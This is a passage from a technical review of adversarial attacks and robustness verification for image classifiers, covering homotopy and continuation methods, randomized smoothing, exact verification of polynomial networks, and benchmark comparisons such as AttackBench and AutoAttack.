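ZO-SGD has the highest success rate, but it changes the images so much that little of the original can remain. Among the other methods, the new method succeeds most often, and the single loop with the derivative rule finds the smallest changes. On CIFAR-10, both succeeded on every image and their changes had almost the same average L2 size, 1.67 and 1.68, but the new method needed a quarter as many steps.

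These sizes may have less to do with the boundary than with sampling noise. Xu normalizes every step to a fixed length α. If the directions were purely random, T steps would lead about α√T away from the image:

| | Inputs | Step length α | Average steps | α√T | Reported L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.065 | 1,247 | 2.3 | 4.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.06 | 597 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1 | 1,389 | 37.3 | 35.8 |

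On ImageNet, the reported size is almost exactly that of a random walk. The attack must have made some progress toward the target class, because a random walk would rarely reach one particular class out of 1,000. But with an angle of 89.5 degrees or more between each step and the gradient, nearly all of the length probably comes from noise that doesn't help change the label. On MNIST, which has far fewer input dimensions, the random part would account for only about a quarter of the squared length.

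An ablation compared shrinking the smoothing width ρ with keeping it fixed. For each image, both versions used the same starting point and the same randomly drawn N and step length. On ImageNet, shrinking ρ raised the success rate from 61% to 80% and reduced the average L2 size of the perturbation from 45.3 to 40.5. However, the fixed version always used the shrinking version's starting width, so the test doesn't show whether a smaller fixed width would have done as well.

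Xu tried several fixed widths on a synthetic function with one very narrow, high peak and one broader, lower peak. In three dimensions, the shrinking width reached an average value of 7.26, compared with 6.23 for the best fixed width. The published average squared distance from the maximum, per coordinate, was 0.23 with the shrinking width and 0.01 with a fixed ρ of 1. This contradicts Xu's claim that the shrinking width's solutions were closer to the maximum than those of every fixed width. Presumably, some runs with the shrinking width landed exactly on the narrow peak, which raised the average value, while others ended at the lower peak.

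### Reducing the noise

*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends Xu's method while keeping ρ fixed. It allows noise distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian and replaces the exponential with a broader class of increasing functions. It also subtracts a baseline from each sample's weight, which addresses a weakness in Xu's estimator.

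That estimator multiplies each random direction by its positive weight exp(N·f) and averages the results. If the weights differ by only about 10% between samples, most of the average comes from random directions that cancel only over a very large number of samples. Subtracting the average weight from each weight removes this part and reduces the noise about tenfold. Jang and colleagues compute this baseline for each sample from the other samples only, because including the sample itself would bias the estimate. They prove that the baseline lowers the bound on the number of steps by a constant factor. The bound grows as d²/ε², compared with d⁴/ε² for Xu's method.

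In their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the baseline seems to matter most. With the new noise and transformation but no baseline, the largest change to any input averaged 0.28, the same as with Xu's 2024 method. Adding the baseline reduced it to 0.20. The single loop with the derivative rule reached 0.22, and ZO-SGD 0.25. These attacks succeeded on at least 99% of the images.

They also attacked a tree-based classifier with 42 inputs, trained on the medical dataset VitalDB. The output of such a classifier is constant almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient, and even an attacker who knows the whole model has reason to sample. All the attacks succeeded. The largest change averaged 0.57 with the baseline and 0.58 without it, compared with 0.65 for Xu's method and 1.24 for the single loop with the derivative rule. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that does not smooth the objective, reached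 0.60.

Better estimates can also speed up attacks that don't use a homotopy. *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) reports that its method, R-AdaZO, took an average of 2,900 steps to change the label of an MNIST image, compared with about 15,500 for ZO-AdaMM. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), a different estimator made ZO-AdaMM 5.92 times faster on an MNIST network. Comparisons between homotopy attacks and plain ZO-AdaMM may therefore overstate what the homotopy contributes.

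### When the smoothed classifier is the target

Randomized smoothing uses the same Gaussian averages to defend against attacks. The defender classifies many copies of the input, each with independent Gaussian noise of a fixed width ρ, and returns the most frequent label. If the original label has probability q > ½ under this noise, no change to the input of L2 size below ρΦ⁻¹(q) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

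The target is then the smoothed model, so shrinking ρ to zero would attack the wrong classifier. With ρ = 1, the pocket between 0.9 and 1.1 doesn't change the smoothed classifier's prediction, because the pocket's class is never the most likely one there. At the input, q is 0.95 and the guaranteed radius is 1.65. The smoothed classifier's closest flip point is at 2.97, so that answer is correct here, although it was misleading for the original classifier.

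*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced SmoothAdv, an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, and used it in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the resulting models had better provable L2 robustness than all earlier models.

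## Following every path in networks with polynomial activations

A method that follows one path can end at the wrong part of the boundary without any sign of failure. If the scores are polynomials, a different kind of continuation can find every candidate for the closest flip point and compare them. It comes from numerical algebraic geometry, the field that solves systems of polynomial equations numerically. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply it to networks whose activation raises each incoming signal to a fixed power, such as c² or c³. The score difference g is then a polynomial in the input, and so are the equations for the closest boundary point,

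x − x₀ + μ∇g(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0.

These equations leave out the condition that no third class scores higher. Alexandr and colleagues prove that the result is still correct if one solves the problem for every wrong class and keeps the nearest solution. Suppose a third class did score higher at the nearest tie. The input's own class scores higher than that third class at x₀ and lower at the tie, so their scores must be equal somewhere on the line segment between the two points. That point would be a closer tie, which is a contradiction.

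### Counting the candidates

Let the boundary be the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 and the input (a, b). The first equation gives x = 2a/(2 + μ) and y = b/(1 + 2μ). Inserting these into the equation of the ellipse leaves a single unknown:

a²/(2 + μ)² + b²/(1 + 2μ)² = 1.

Clearing the denominators produces a polynomial of degree four in μ, so there are four solutions. For the input (0.5, 0.25), all of them are real:

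| Solution | (0.61, 0.95) | (0.73, −0.93) | (1.98, −0.13) | (−2.00, −0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the input | 0.71 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 2.52 |
| Type | closest point | local minimum | local maximum | farthest point |

A descent method could stop at the second solution, but comparing all four distances gives the right answer. For the input (1, 0.5), two solutions are real and two are complex. The number of real solutions changes when the input crosses the curve formed by the ellipse's centers of curvature, where two solutions merge and the matrix J is singular.

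For the circle x² + y² = 1, the same steps give (1 + 2μ)² = a² + b². This equation has two solutions for μ, one giving the nearest point on the circle and the other the farthest.

Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013) named this count the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*. It is the number of complex solutions for a generic input, meaning any input outside an exceptional set of measure zero. The ED degree is four for an ellipse and two for a circle.

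The ED degree doesn't count points where the boundary has a cusp or crosses itself, but the closest point can be one of these. Draisma and colleagues give the example of the cardioid, a heart-shaped curve with a cusp. For inputs in a small region next to the cusp, the only real solution is the farthest point on the curve, so the closest point is the cusp. Boundaries with such points are exceptional among polynomial networks, but a solver that ignores these points can miss the closest one.

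### Starting from a system with known solutions

To find all solutions of a system F(z) = 0, where z contains both x and μ, we begin with a system G(z) = 0 whose solutions we know. The simplest choice replaces the kth equation, of degree d, with zₖᵈ = 1, which has d complex solutions. The number of starting points is then the product of the degrees. By Bézout's theorem, F has at most that many isolated solutions.

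For the ellipse, the three equations in x, y and μ all have degree two, so there are eight starting points. Four of the paths lead to the four solutions, and the other four diverge to infinity. *Polyhedral* start systems take into account which terms occur in the equations and can avoid many such divergent paths.

The homotopy is

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z),

with a randomly chosen complex number γ. A predictor–corrector method follows each path from t = 0 to t = 1. The paths are independent of one another, so many processors can share the work. At the end, we discard the complex solutions and keep the real one nearest to the input.

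### Why the paths don't turn back

The random constant removes the turning points where tracking a single real path can fail. The earlier cubic, x³ − 3x = 6t − 3, has three solutions for each t, counting complex ones, and two of them merge at t = 1/6 and again at t = 5/6. A real t has to pass through both values.

Let G be the cubic's equation at t = 0 and F its equation at t = 1. Dividing the homotopy by γ(1 − t) + t shows that it has the same solutions as the original cubic with t replaced by

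s = t/(t + γ(1 − t)).

With γ = i, s moves from 0 to 1 along a half-circle in the complex plane. It passes through 0.5 − 0.5i and avoids both 1/6 and 5/6, so the three solutions never meet.

The path that starts at the real solution −2.10 ends at the complex solution −1.05 − 0.57i. The path that starts at 1.05 − 0.57i ends at the real solution 2.10. The method therefore has to follow every path, including those that start at complex points, because a real starting point need not lead to a real solution.

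Bates, Breiding and colleagues (2023) explain the general case in *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra*. The parameter values at which solutions merge satisfy a polynomial equation in complex numbers, so they form a set with at least two fewer real dimensions than the parameter space. A typical curve misses such a set, just as a typical curve in the plane misses a given point. With probability one, the paths therefore stay smooth until the end, and together they reach every isolated solution of F. This guarantee is specific to polynomials. It requires a start system with enough solutions, and we have no such system for a general smooth function.

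### What certification adds

The guarantee applies to exact paths, but a computer takes finite steps with rounded numbers. If two paths pass close to each other, the corrector can jump from one to the other, and the method then finds one solution twice and misses another. A missed solution can only make the boundary seem farther away than it is, which can make the network seem more robust than it is.

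One remedy is to prove that each step stays on its path. Beltrán and Leykin (2009), in *Certified numerical homotopy tracking*, developed a tracker that does this because existing software relied on heuristics. Another remedy is to check the solutions afterward. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, added a fast check to HomotopyContinuation.jl, the software that Alexandr and colleagues use.

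The check puts a small box around each computed solution and applies a version of Newton's method to the whole box, with bounds on every rounding error. If the result lies inside the box, the box contains a true solution, and a second condition ensures that it contains only one. For the cubic at t = 1, the Newton step maps the interval [2.10, 2.11] to about [2.1037, 2.1039], which proves that exactly one solution lies in the smaller interval.

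The check can also prove that a solution is real and that two solutions are different. A single certified real solution gives a rigorous upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but a lower bound requires a complete list of solutions. Certification alone does not rule out further solutions. If the number of distinct certified solutions equals a proven upper limit, such as the ED degree, the list is complete, and the smallest distance among the real solutions is the exact distance to the boundary, provided that the boundary has no cusps or crossings.

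### How fast the number of paths grows

For a general boundary of degree d in n dimensions, the ED degree is

d·(1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

With d = 4 and n = 10, the ED degree is 118,096. A network with ten inputs and two wide layers of quadratic activations has a boundary of degree 4, because each layer doubles the degree. The simple start system would need 4¹¹ paths, or about 4.2 million. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the ED degree would be around 10³⁷⁴, so following every path is impossible.

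Alexandr and colleagues show that for a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, the exponent depends on the smaller of n and h, so it can stay small even when there are many inputs. The scores depend only on h weighted sums of the inputs, so the closest boundary point differs from x₀ only in the directions of the h weight vectors. With 784 pixels and ten cubic neurons, the ED degree is 3,069. For quadratic neurons, it is twice the smaller of n and h, or at most 1,568 for MNIST. We can also reduce the quadratic problem to one equation in μ, as with the ellipse, so we don't need a homotopy.

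Depth is much more expensive. With quadratic activations, the 12 hidden layers of the 2019 flip-point networks would give a boundary of degree 4,096. If every layer had at least ten neurons, ten inputs would be enough for an ED degree of about 10³⁶. Narrow layers reduce the count. In the small networks for which Alexandr and colleagues computed it, the reduction ranged from 20% to 88%, as these examples show:

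| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | Degree of the boundary | General formula | Computed ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | c² | 4 | 52 | 36 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | c² | 4 | 160 | 128 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | c² | 4 | 484 | 260 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | c² | 8 | 456 | 328 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | c³ | 9 | 657 | 333 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | c³ | 9 | 657 | 81 |

The last network has the largest reduction because its narrow first layer makes its scores depend on only two weighted sums of the inputs.

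Most paths usually lead to complex solutions, which the method throws away. For random networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the average number of real solutions grows at most like dⁿᐟ², while the ED degree grows like dⁿ. With one input and d = 9, there are nine solutions, of which about 2.2 are real on average. Since we can't tell in advance which paths will end at real solutions, we have to follow them all.

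They also computed ED degrees for *lightning self-attention*, a simplified attention layer without softmax whose outputs are cubic polynomials. With ten input numbers, the largest ED degree was 1,155, compared with 3,069 for a general cubic. Following 3,069 paths would waste most of the computation on paths that diverge, and these can also make the tracker lose valid solutions.

They therefore started from a single solution, which they obtained by choosing a random complex point and setting the last layer's bias so that the point lies on the boundary. Algorithm A2 makes its input a flip point in the same way. Then they moved the network's parameters around closed loops. Such a loop can carry one solution to another, just as a loop around t = 5/6 exchanges the two solutions of the cubic that merge there. The search stops when further loops find no new solutions, but this heuristic doesn't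 prove that all solutions have been found.

### Tests on networks with eight inputs

Alexandr and colleagues tested the method on 160 inputs to small networks with eight input units, one hidden layer and two classes. The inputs and their labels were random. For half of the inputs, they also trained the network to put a nearby point in the other class, making that point an adversarial example. Its distance from the input was between 98% and 100% of a radius ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5. A correct method must not certify any of these inputs as robust within ε.

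The method passed this test on all 80 inputs with a planted example. It also found that 34 of the other 80 had a boundary point within ε. It certified the remaining 46, but the benchmark doesn't contain the correct answer for these, so a wrong certificate among them would go unnoticed. The computing times were:

| Hidden neurons | Activation | ED degree by the formula | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
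| 6 | c² | 12 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 10 | c² | 16 | 0.03 |
| 6 | c³ | 189 | 5.4–5.8 |
| 10 | c³ | 765 | 4.5–4.6 |

Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call the ED degree a good indicator of how long an exact solution takes. Here it is only a rough indicator, because the cubic networks with six neurons have a quarter as many solutions as those with ten but took longer. Presumably the solver also followed many paths that diverged.

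At about 6 milliseconds per solution, the rate for the largest networks, following the 118,096 solutions for degree four and ten inputs would take roughly 12 minutes. With 20 inputs, there would be about 7 billion solutions, and following them one after another would take more than a year. These estimates are too low because each step takes longer in a larger system.

Alexandr and colleagues describe the resulting distances as exact and certified. However, they count a solution as real if its imaginary parts are below a tolerance, then take the nearest real solution. A rigorous certificate would also need the interval check and a comparison with the ED degree. The procedure also ignores limits on pixel values, so the closest point may not be a valid image, although its distance is still a valid lower bound.

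### Approximating other networks by polynomials

A softmax after the last layer doesn't interfere with the method, because it never changes which score is highest. The method can't directly handle ReLU or a softmax inside an attention layer, because neither is a polynomial. We can approximate them by polynomials, but the exact answer for the approximation may be wrong for the original network.

For signals between −1 and 1, the best quadratic approximation of the ReLU is (c² + c + 1/8)/2, with a largest error of 1/16. Take the score difference

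g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.03

and an input at 0.5. The only flip point is at 0.03, which is 0.47 away. If we replace the ReLU with the quadratic, the closest flip point moves to −0.07, which is 0.57 away. A method that certified this distance would be wrong, even if it had computed the solution to a thousand digits.

We can restore the guarantee by bounding the approximation error. Let p be the polynomial that replaces g, and suppose the two never differ by more than η in the region we are searching. If p is greater than η everywhere within some radius of the input, g must be positive there. The distance to the closest point where p = η is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the original network's decision boundary. Similarly, the distance to the closest point where p = −η is an upper bound. In the example, η is 1/16, and the true distance of 0.47 lies between the bounds of 0.44 and 0.76.

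As with softplus, the errors accumulate across the layers of a deep network. A higher-degree polynomial reduces the error in each layer but rapidly increases the number of paths. The bound also holds only while every signal stays within the range of the approximation, and polynomials can diverge quickly from the ReLU outside it.

For ReLU networks, using the linear regions directly is usually better. Alexandr and colleagues point out that the ED degree within a region is one, because the boundary there is flat. The difficulty is that there are many regions, and GeoCert searches them in order of distance.

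## Comparison with the strongest gradient-based attacks

Exact methods only work on small networks, so on image networks of ordinary size a continuation method has to be compared with other attacks that give only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. The strongest of these date from 2019 to 2021. DDN, FAB, FMN and ALMA look for the smallest perturbation, and AutoAttack searches within a fixed distance of the input. Several of them already change a radius, penalty or step length gradually during a run, but none smooths the network. No published test seems to compare a continuation attack with them on the same robust models in the L2 or L∞ norm.

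### DDN and FMN: an adjustable radius

Rony and colleagues introduced DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) in 2019. The attack stores a direction and a radius separately, and each step has three parts:

1. Divide the gradient of the loss by its length, and add a multiple of it to the direction.
2. Shrink the radius by 5% if the current point has a wrong label. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.
3. Move to the point that lies at this radius from the input in the new direction.

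DDN divides the gradient by its length and scales the result by a multiple that decreases over the run. The division makes the attack insensitive to how small the gradient is, as long as it isn't zero. In the earlier one-neuron example, the gradient at the input was about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ and the flip point was 2 away. DDN starts with a radius of 1 and uses only the gradient's sign here, so it crosses the boundary after 15 steps without any homotopy. This works in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic many processors round such a small gradient to zero, which leaves DDN with no direction to follow. The gradient is also zero on the flat part of a ReLU, so DDN has the same problem there.

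After crossing the boundary, DDN moves back and forth across it in steps of about 5%. FMN, which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, shrinks these steps over time. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius to the current distance plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance. It also allows points inside the radius and works in all the common norms.

The radius corresponds to the parameter t in a homotopy. Each radius has a perturbation with the highest loss, and both attacks roughly follow this perturbation as the radius changes, taking one gradient step per radius. But the network's score function does not depend on the radius, so changing the radius does not remove the function's plateaus or local minima.

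### FAB and ALMA: close relatives of the flip-point equations

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), by Croce and Hein, extends DeepFool, which projects the current point onto the linearized boundary. To stay close to the original input x₀, FAB also projects x₀ onto the same plane and mixes the two results:

xₙₑₓₜ = (1 − α)·P(x) + α·P(x₀), with α at most 0.1,

where P is the projection, which respects the pixel limits. FAB steps slightly past the plane, and whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back toward x₀ and continues.

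The point P(x₀) solves the two equations for the closest flip point with the boundary replaced by a plane. FAB therefore takes a Newton step without second derivatives, and is the most similar of these attacks to a continuation method's corrector. Because the step ignores curvature, the error can grow. Near the closest point, a full step to P(x₀) multiplies the error along the boundary by dκ, where d is the distance and κ the curvature, as before. If the other class is a ball of radius 1/3 whose surface is 1 away, dκ is −3, and the error triples at each step. With α = 0.1, the error shrinks, because the factor is 1 − 0.1·(1 + 3) = 0.6. The small α also helps at corners. In the earlier wedge example, Newton's method alternated between two points 0.71 from the closest flip point, and mixing with α = 0.1 reduces this distance to about 0.07.

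ALMA, which Rony and colleagues published in 2021, minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for keeping the correct label. It adjusts the penalty weight during a single run, whereas Carlini and Wagner search for it in separate runs. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a penalty with an estimate of the multiplier μ in the flip-point equations. A simple example is minimizing ½x² subject to x = 1. With the penalty ½(1 − x)² alone, the solution is x = 0.5, and only an infinite penalty weight would give 1. The augmented Lagrangian adds the term μ(1 − x) and raises μ by the remaining error 1 − x after each solve. The solutions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1 with the same penalty weight. ALMA updates μ after every gradient step instead of solving each problem completely, and raises the penalty weight if progress stalls.

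### AutoAttack: a step length that adapts

AutoAttack, also by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Two are versions of APGD (Auto-PGD), one with the cross-entropy loss and one that targets specific wrong classes. The other two are a targeted version of FAB and the black-box Square attack, which changes random square patches. RobustBench, the most common ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack.

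APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At fixed checkpoints, if the loss has risen too rarely or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. This schedule needs no manual tuning. Using a longer list of attacks seems to add little. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that an extended version raised attack success by no more than 0.08% and took over five times as much computation.

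The targeted version of APGD uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) instead of cross-entropy. In its untargeted form, this loss is

−(z_y − max over k ≠ y of zₖ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by 200 does not change the ratio, so the loss still has a usable gradient in the saturated three-class example, where the gradient of the cross-entropy was exactly zero. But the ratio can mislead in another way. With logits of 8, 7 and 6, its gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.25, 1). A step in this direction raises the loss because the gap to the third class grows faster, in relative terms, than the gap to the second. Both gaps grow, however, so the point moves away from both boundaries. FAB would reach the nearest boundary in its first step, since the scores are linear. An ensemble can therefore succeed where one of its members fails.

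### G-PGA: a surrogate without a path back

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, use a surrogate to get an attack out of local minima, so their method is closely related to continuation. They studied gradient masking caused by label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the target for the correct class below 100% and divides the remainder among the other classes. In one experiment, they trained a network on one-step adversarial examples with large random starts. Increasing the label smoothing raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%, although the network was not nearly that robust.

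G-PGA (Guided Projected Gradient Attack) uses a second network, the surrogate, that doesn't mask its gradients. At each step, the attack runs the current image through both networks and takes an ordinary PGD step using the gradient of a two-part loss. The first part rewards logits of the attacked network that point in the same direction as the surrogate's and away from those for the original image. The second is a cross-entropy loss on the attacked network's logits, rescaled with the surrogate's.

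The surrogate stays the same throughout the run, and its weight in the loss never falls to zero. The attack doesn't need to return to the original problem because it only has to change the real network's label, which it can check at any step. However, the perturbation that maximizes its loss may not be the most damaging one for the real network, and the attack doesn't look for the closest flip point. Gradually removing the surrogate from the loss could turn the attack into a continuation method, but Naseer and colleagues do not test this.

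Their results on Feature Scattering, a defense that uses label smoothing, show how much the surrogate contributes. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per color value:

| | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | G-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 40.8% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 44.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

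G-PGA clearly beats PGD, but so do the surrogate-free attacks that use a better loss or linearize the logits. FAB matches G-PGA on CIFAR-10, and APGD with the DLR loss comes close on CIFAR-100. G-PGA needed only 50 steps, compared with 100 for the others. On networks without this kind of masking, G-PGA matched AutoAttack or did slightly better. It took 88 minutes on CIFAR-100, compared with 2,598 for the full AutoAttack and 581 for a faster version.

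### What AttackBench measured

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Each attack could use 2,000 passes through the network per image. This allows about 1,000 gradient steps, because each step needs a forward pass to compute the outputs and a backward pass to compute the gradient. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget that worked.

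They combined the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image into an empirical best attack. An attack's *optimality* on a model is then

(ε₀ − average distance of the attack) / (ε₀ − average distance of the best attack),

where ε₀ is the largest of the best distances, the averages cover the correctly classified images, and any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀. This is equivalent to their definition, which uses the areas under the curves of accuracy against perturbation size. The leading attacks, averaged over the models, were:

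| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD-L1 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2% |

PDPGD is a penalty method that updates the penalty weight along with the perturbation. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the leading attacks normalize the gradient and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step length. They list no continuation method that turns a smoothed network or objective back into the original.

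An attack can score highly despite fairly large errors in distance. Suppose the best distances average 0.1 and the largest is 0.5. An attack whose distances average 0.12, or 20% too long, still scores (0.5 − 0.12)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 95%. A search along a single gradient found distances 6% too long on the 2019 ship-and-plane network, and the same error in this example would give a score of 98.5%. A continuation attack could therefore shorten perturbations noticeably and gain only a few points.

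The averages also hide large differences between models. The extended version, *AttackBench* (2024), gives scores for each CIFAR-10 model. These are the L2 results for the implementations in one library, AdvLib:

| Model | DDN | FMN | FAB | ALMA | APGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 98.9% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Certified defense | 88.7% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 82.8% | 70.6% | 58.2% |
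| Adversarial training (2019) | 98.0% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 62.5% | 94.9% | 81.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 83.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% | 37.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Adversarial training (2023) | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 94.4% |

On the undefended model and the newest adversarially trained one, all six attacks are already close to the best known distances. A new method has more room to improve on the certified defense, where even DDN reaches only 88.7%. Other attacks must have found much smaller perturbations for some of the images, so DDN probably got stuck at local minima.

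The k-winners-take-all model, whose outputs jump almost everywhere, would be a hard test for continuation. FAB changed the label of nearly every image on this model, but its perturbations were so large that FAB's score was close to zero. Like FAB, a Newton corrector relies on linearizing the boundary, so a continuation method would probably fail similarly unless its smoothing averaged over the jumps.

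Some of the lower scores may be unreliable. On the undefended model, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and changed no labels, so its optimality should be zero by definition, but it is listed as 66.2%.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks. They also warn that the choice of implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD's optimality was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The weaker version ran five random starts at each budget, which used up its passes before it reached smaller budgets.

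*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines minimum-norm attacks into ensembles. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that most improves the ensemble's average optimality per added pass. Some attacks receive only 100 to 200 passes because they rarely improve their results after that. On 13 defenses not used to build the ensembles, the L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 with 4,000 passes, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The L1 ensemble matched or beat it on 8 with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000.

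Gradient-based attacks still miss adversarial examples within their budgets. In *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) added a limit on the change to each color value in L1 attacks. On a vision transformer, limiting each change to 4/255 raised APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. Any perturbation allowed under this limit is also allowed without it, so the attack without the limit must have missed adversarial examples on at least 3.75% of the images. This result suggests a simple continuation method that would start with a tight limit and then loosen it, using each solution as a warm start. Shirian and colleagues solve the problem separately for each limit. They cite the 2021 homotopy attack by Zhu and colleagues but do not test it.

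The closest existing comparisons cover sparse and black-box attacks. Among sparse attacks, SAIF and ATOS did better than the 2021 homotopy attack. In the black-box comparisons, the competitors were other methods that estimate gradients from samples. Neither set of comparisons shows how a path of flip points would compare with DDN, FMN or AutoAttack.

### Where continuation might have an advantage

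A continuation method that starts with the input on the decision boundary always has a flip point to follow, at least at the start. This seems to help little on images, because DDN found an adversarial example for every image in AttackBench's L2 results. The difficulty there is finding a closer one.

Continuation methods have a better chance of improving on these attacks in flat regions of the loss, but only if the gradients there are exactly zero or point in useless directions. Strong attacks already handle gradients that are merely small by normalizing them and computing the loss from logits. A smoothed surrogate can still provide a search direction when hidden neurons have saturated completely.

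The strongest case for homotopy methods may be data that mix numbers and categories. In one experiment on such data, the 2019 homotopy found closer flip points than direct solvers for about 40% of the records. DDN and its relatives move continuously through the input space and have no rule for keeping exactly one category active. AttackBench covers only images, so its rankings are of little help for mixed data.

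The main objection to continuation methods is the amount of computation they need. If the 2019 method follows nine paths of ten steps each, it has 90 subproblems to solve, and AttackBench's budget of about 1,000 gradients leaves only about 11 for each. DDN can use all 1,000 on the real network and keep the best result it finds. Continuation methods also can't guarantee that they find the closest flip point.

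Random restarts offer some of the same benefits with less effort. If one direct run finds the closest flip point with probability p, and a continuation run takes as much computation as m direct runs, the continuation run has to succeed with a probability above

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If each restart finds an adversarial example with probability p, the probability that at least one of m restarts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 30% and m = 10, this is 97%, which leaves almost no room for improvement. With p = 2%, it is only 18%, so a continuation path that found an adversarial example half of the time would be clearly better. Continuation is therefore most promising on inputs where restarts rarely succeed. The formula assumes independent restarts, so restarts that begin close together would be less effective.

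### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use the same networks, images and norm for every method. The AttackBench models would suit L2 because the leading attacks' scores on them are already known. In ReLU networks, a smooth function such as softplus would need to replace ReLU during the continuation, but only perturbations that change the original network's label should count. Each method should get the same number of forward and backward passes, including those through a surrogate. The test should cover at least two limits, for example 2,000 and 20,000 passes, because a continuation method may need more computation to outperform the other attacks.

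To isolate the effect of the path, we need several versions of the same attack:

- the full continuation method
- the same optimizer run directly on the original network (η = 1) with the same total number of passes
- the same optimizer with random restarts that use up the remaining passes
- a direct jump from the smoothed network to the original, which tests whether the steps in between matter
- DDN, FMN, APGD and an ensemble of them

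Every attack should finish with bisection between the input and the adversarial example, so that small overshoots don't affect the ranking. The established attacks also need proper tuning. In *HO-FMN* (2024), the best of three tuned settings lowered the accuracy of six models under FMN by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points compared with the default settings. An untuned baseline could make a new attack look better by the same amount.

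The results should include the median distance and the full curve of success rate against perturbation size. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out that a minimum-norm attack provides the whole curve in one run. It would also help to report how often each method finds a perturbation at least 1% shorter than any other method's, because a continuation method could be useful in an ensemble even if it is worse on average. If this rate is 5%, its standard error would be 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.2 with 100.

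All these measurements compare attacks only with one another. Measuring how often the attacks find the true closest flip point requires networks small enough for an exact solver. GeoCert or mixed-integer programming can provide verified distances for networks with a few dozen ReLUs. Exact solvers tend to finish sooner when the boundary is close, so leaving out unfinished images would bias the test toward easy cases. The test can use GeoCert's lower bound for the unfinished images instead.

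A larger test could use networks with one hidden layer of quadratic activations. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, we can find the closest flip point for these networks by solving a single equation in μ, even with all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Their boundaries are simpler than those of deep networks, so success on them would be weak evidence that a continuation method works on deep networks. But if the method often missed the closest flip point even on these networks, it would be unlikely to do better on larger ones.
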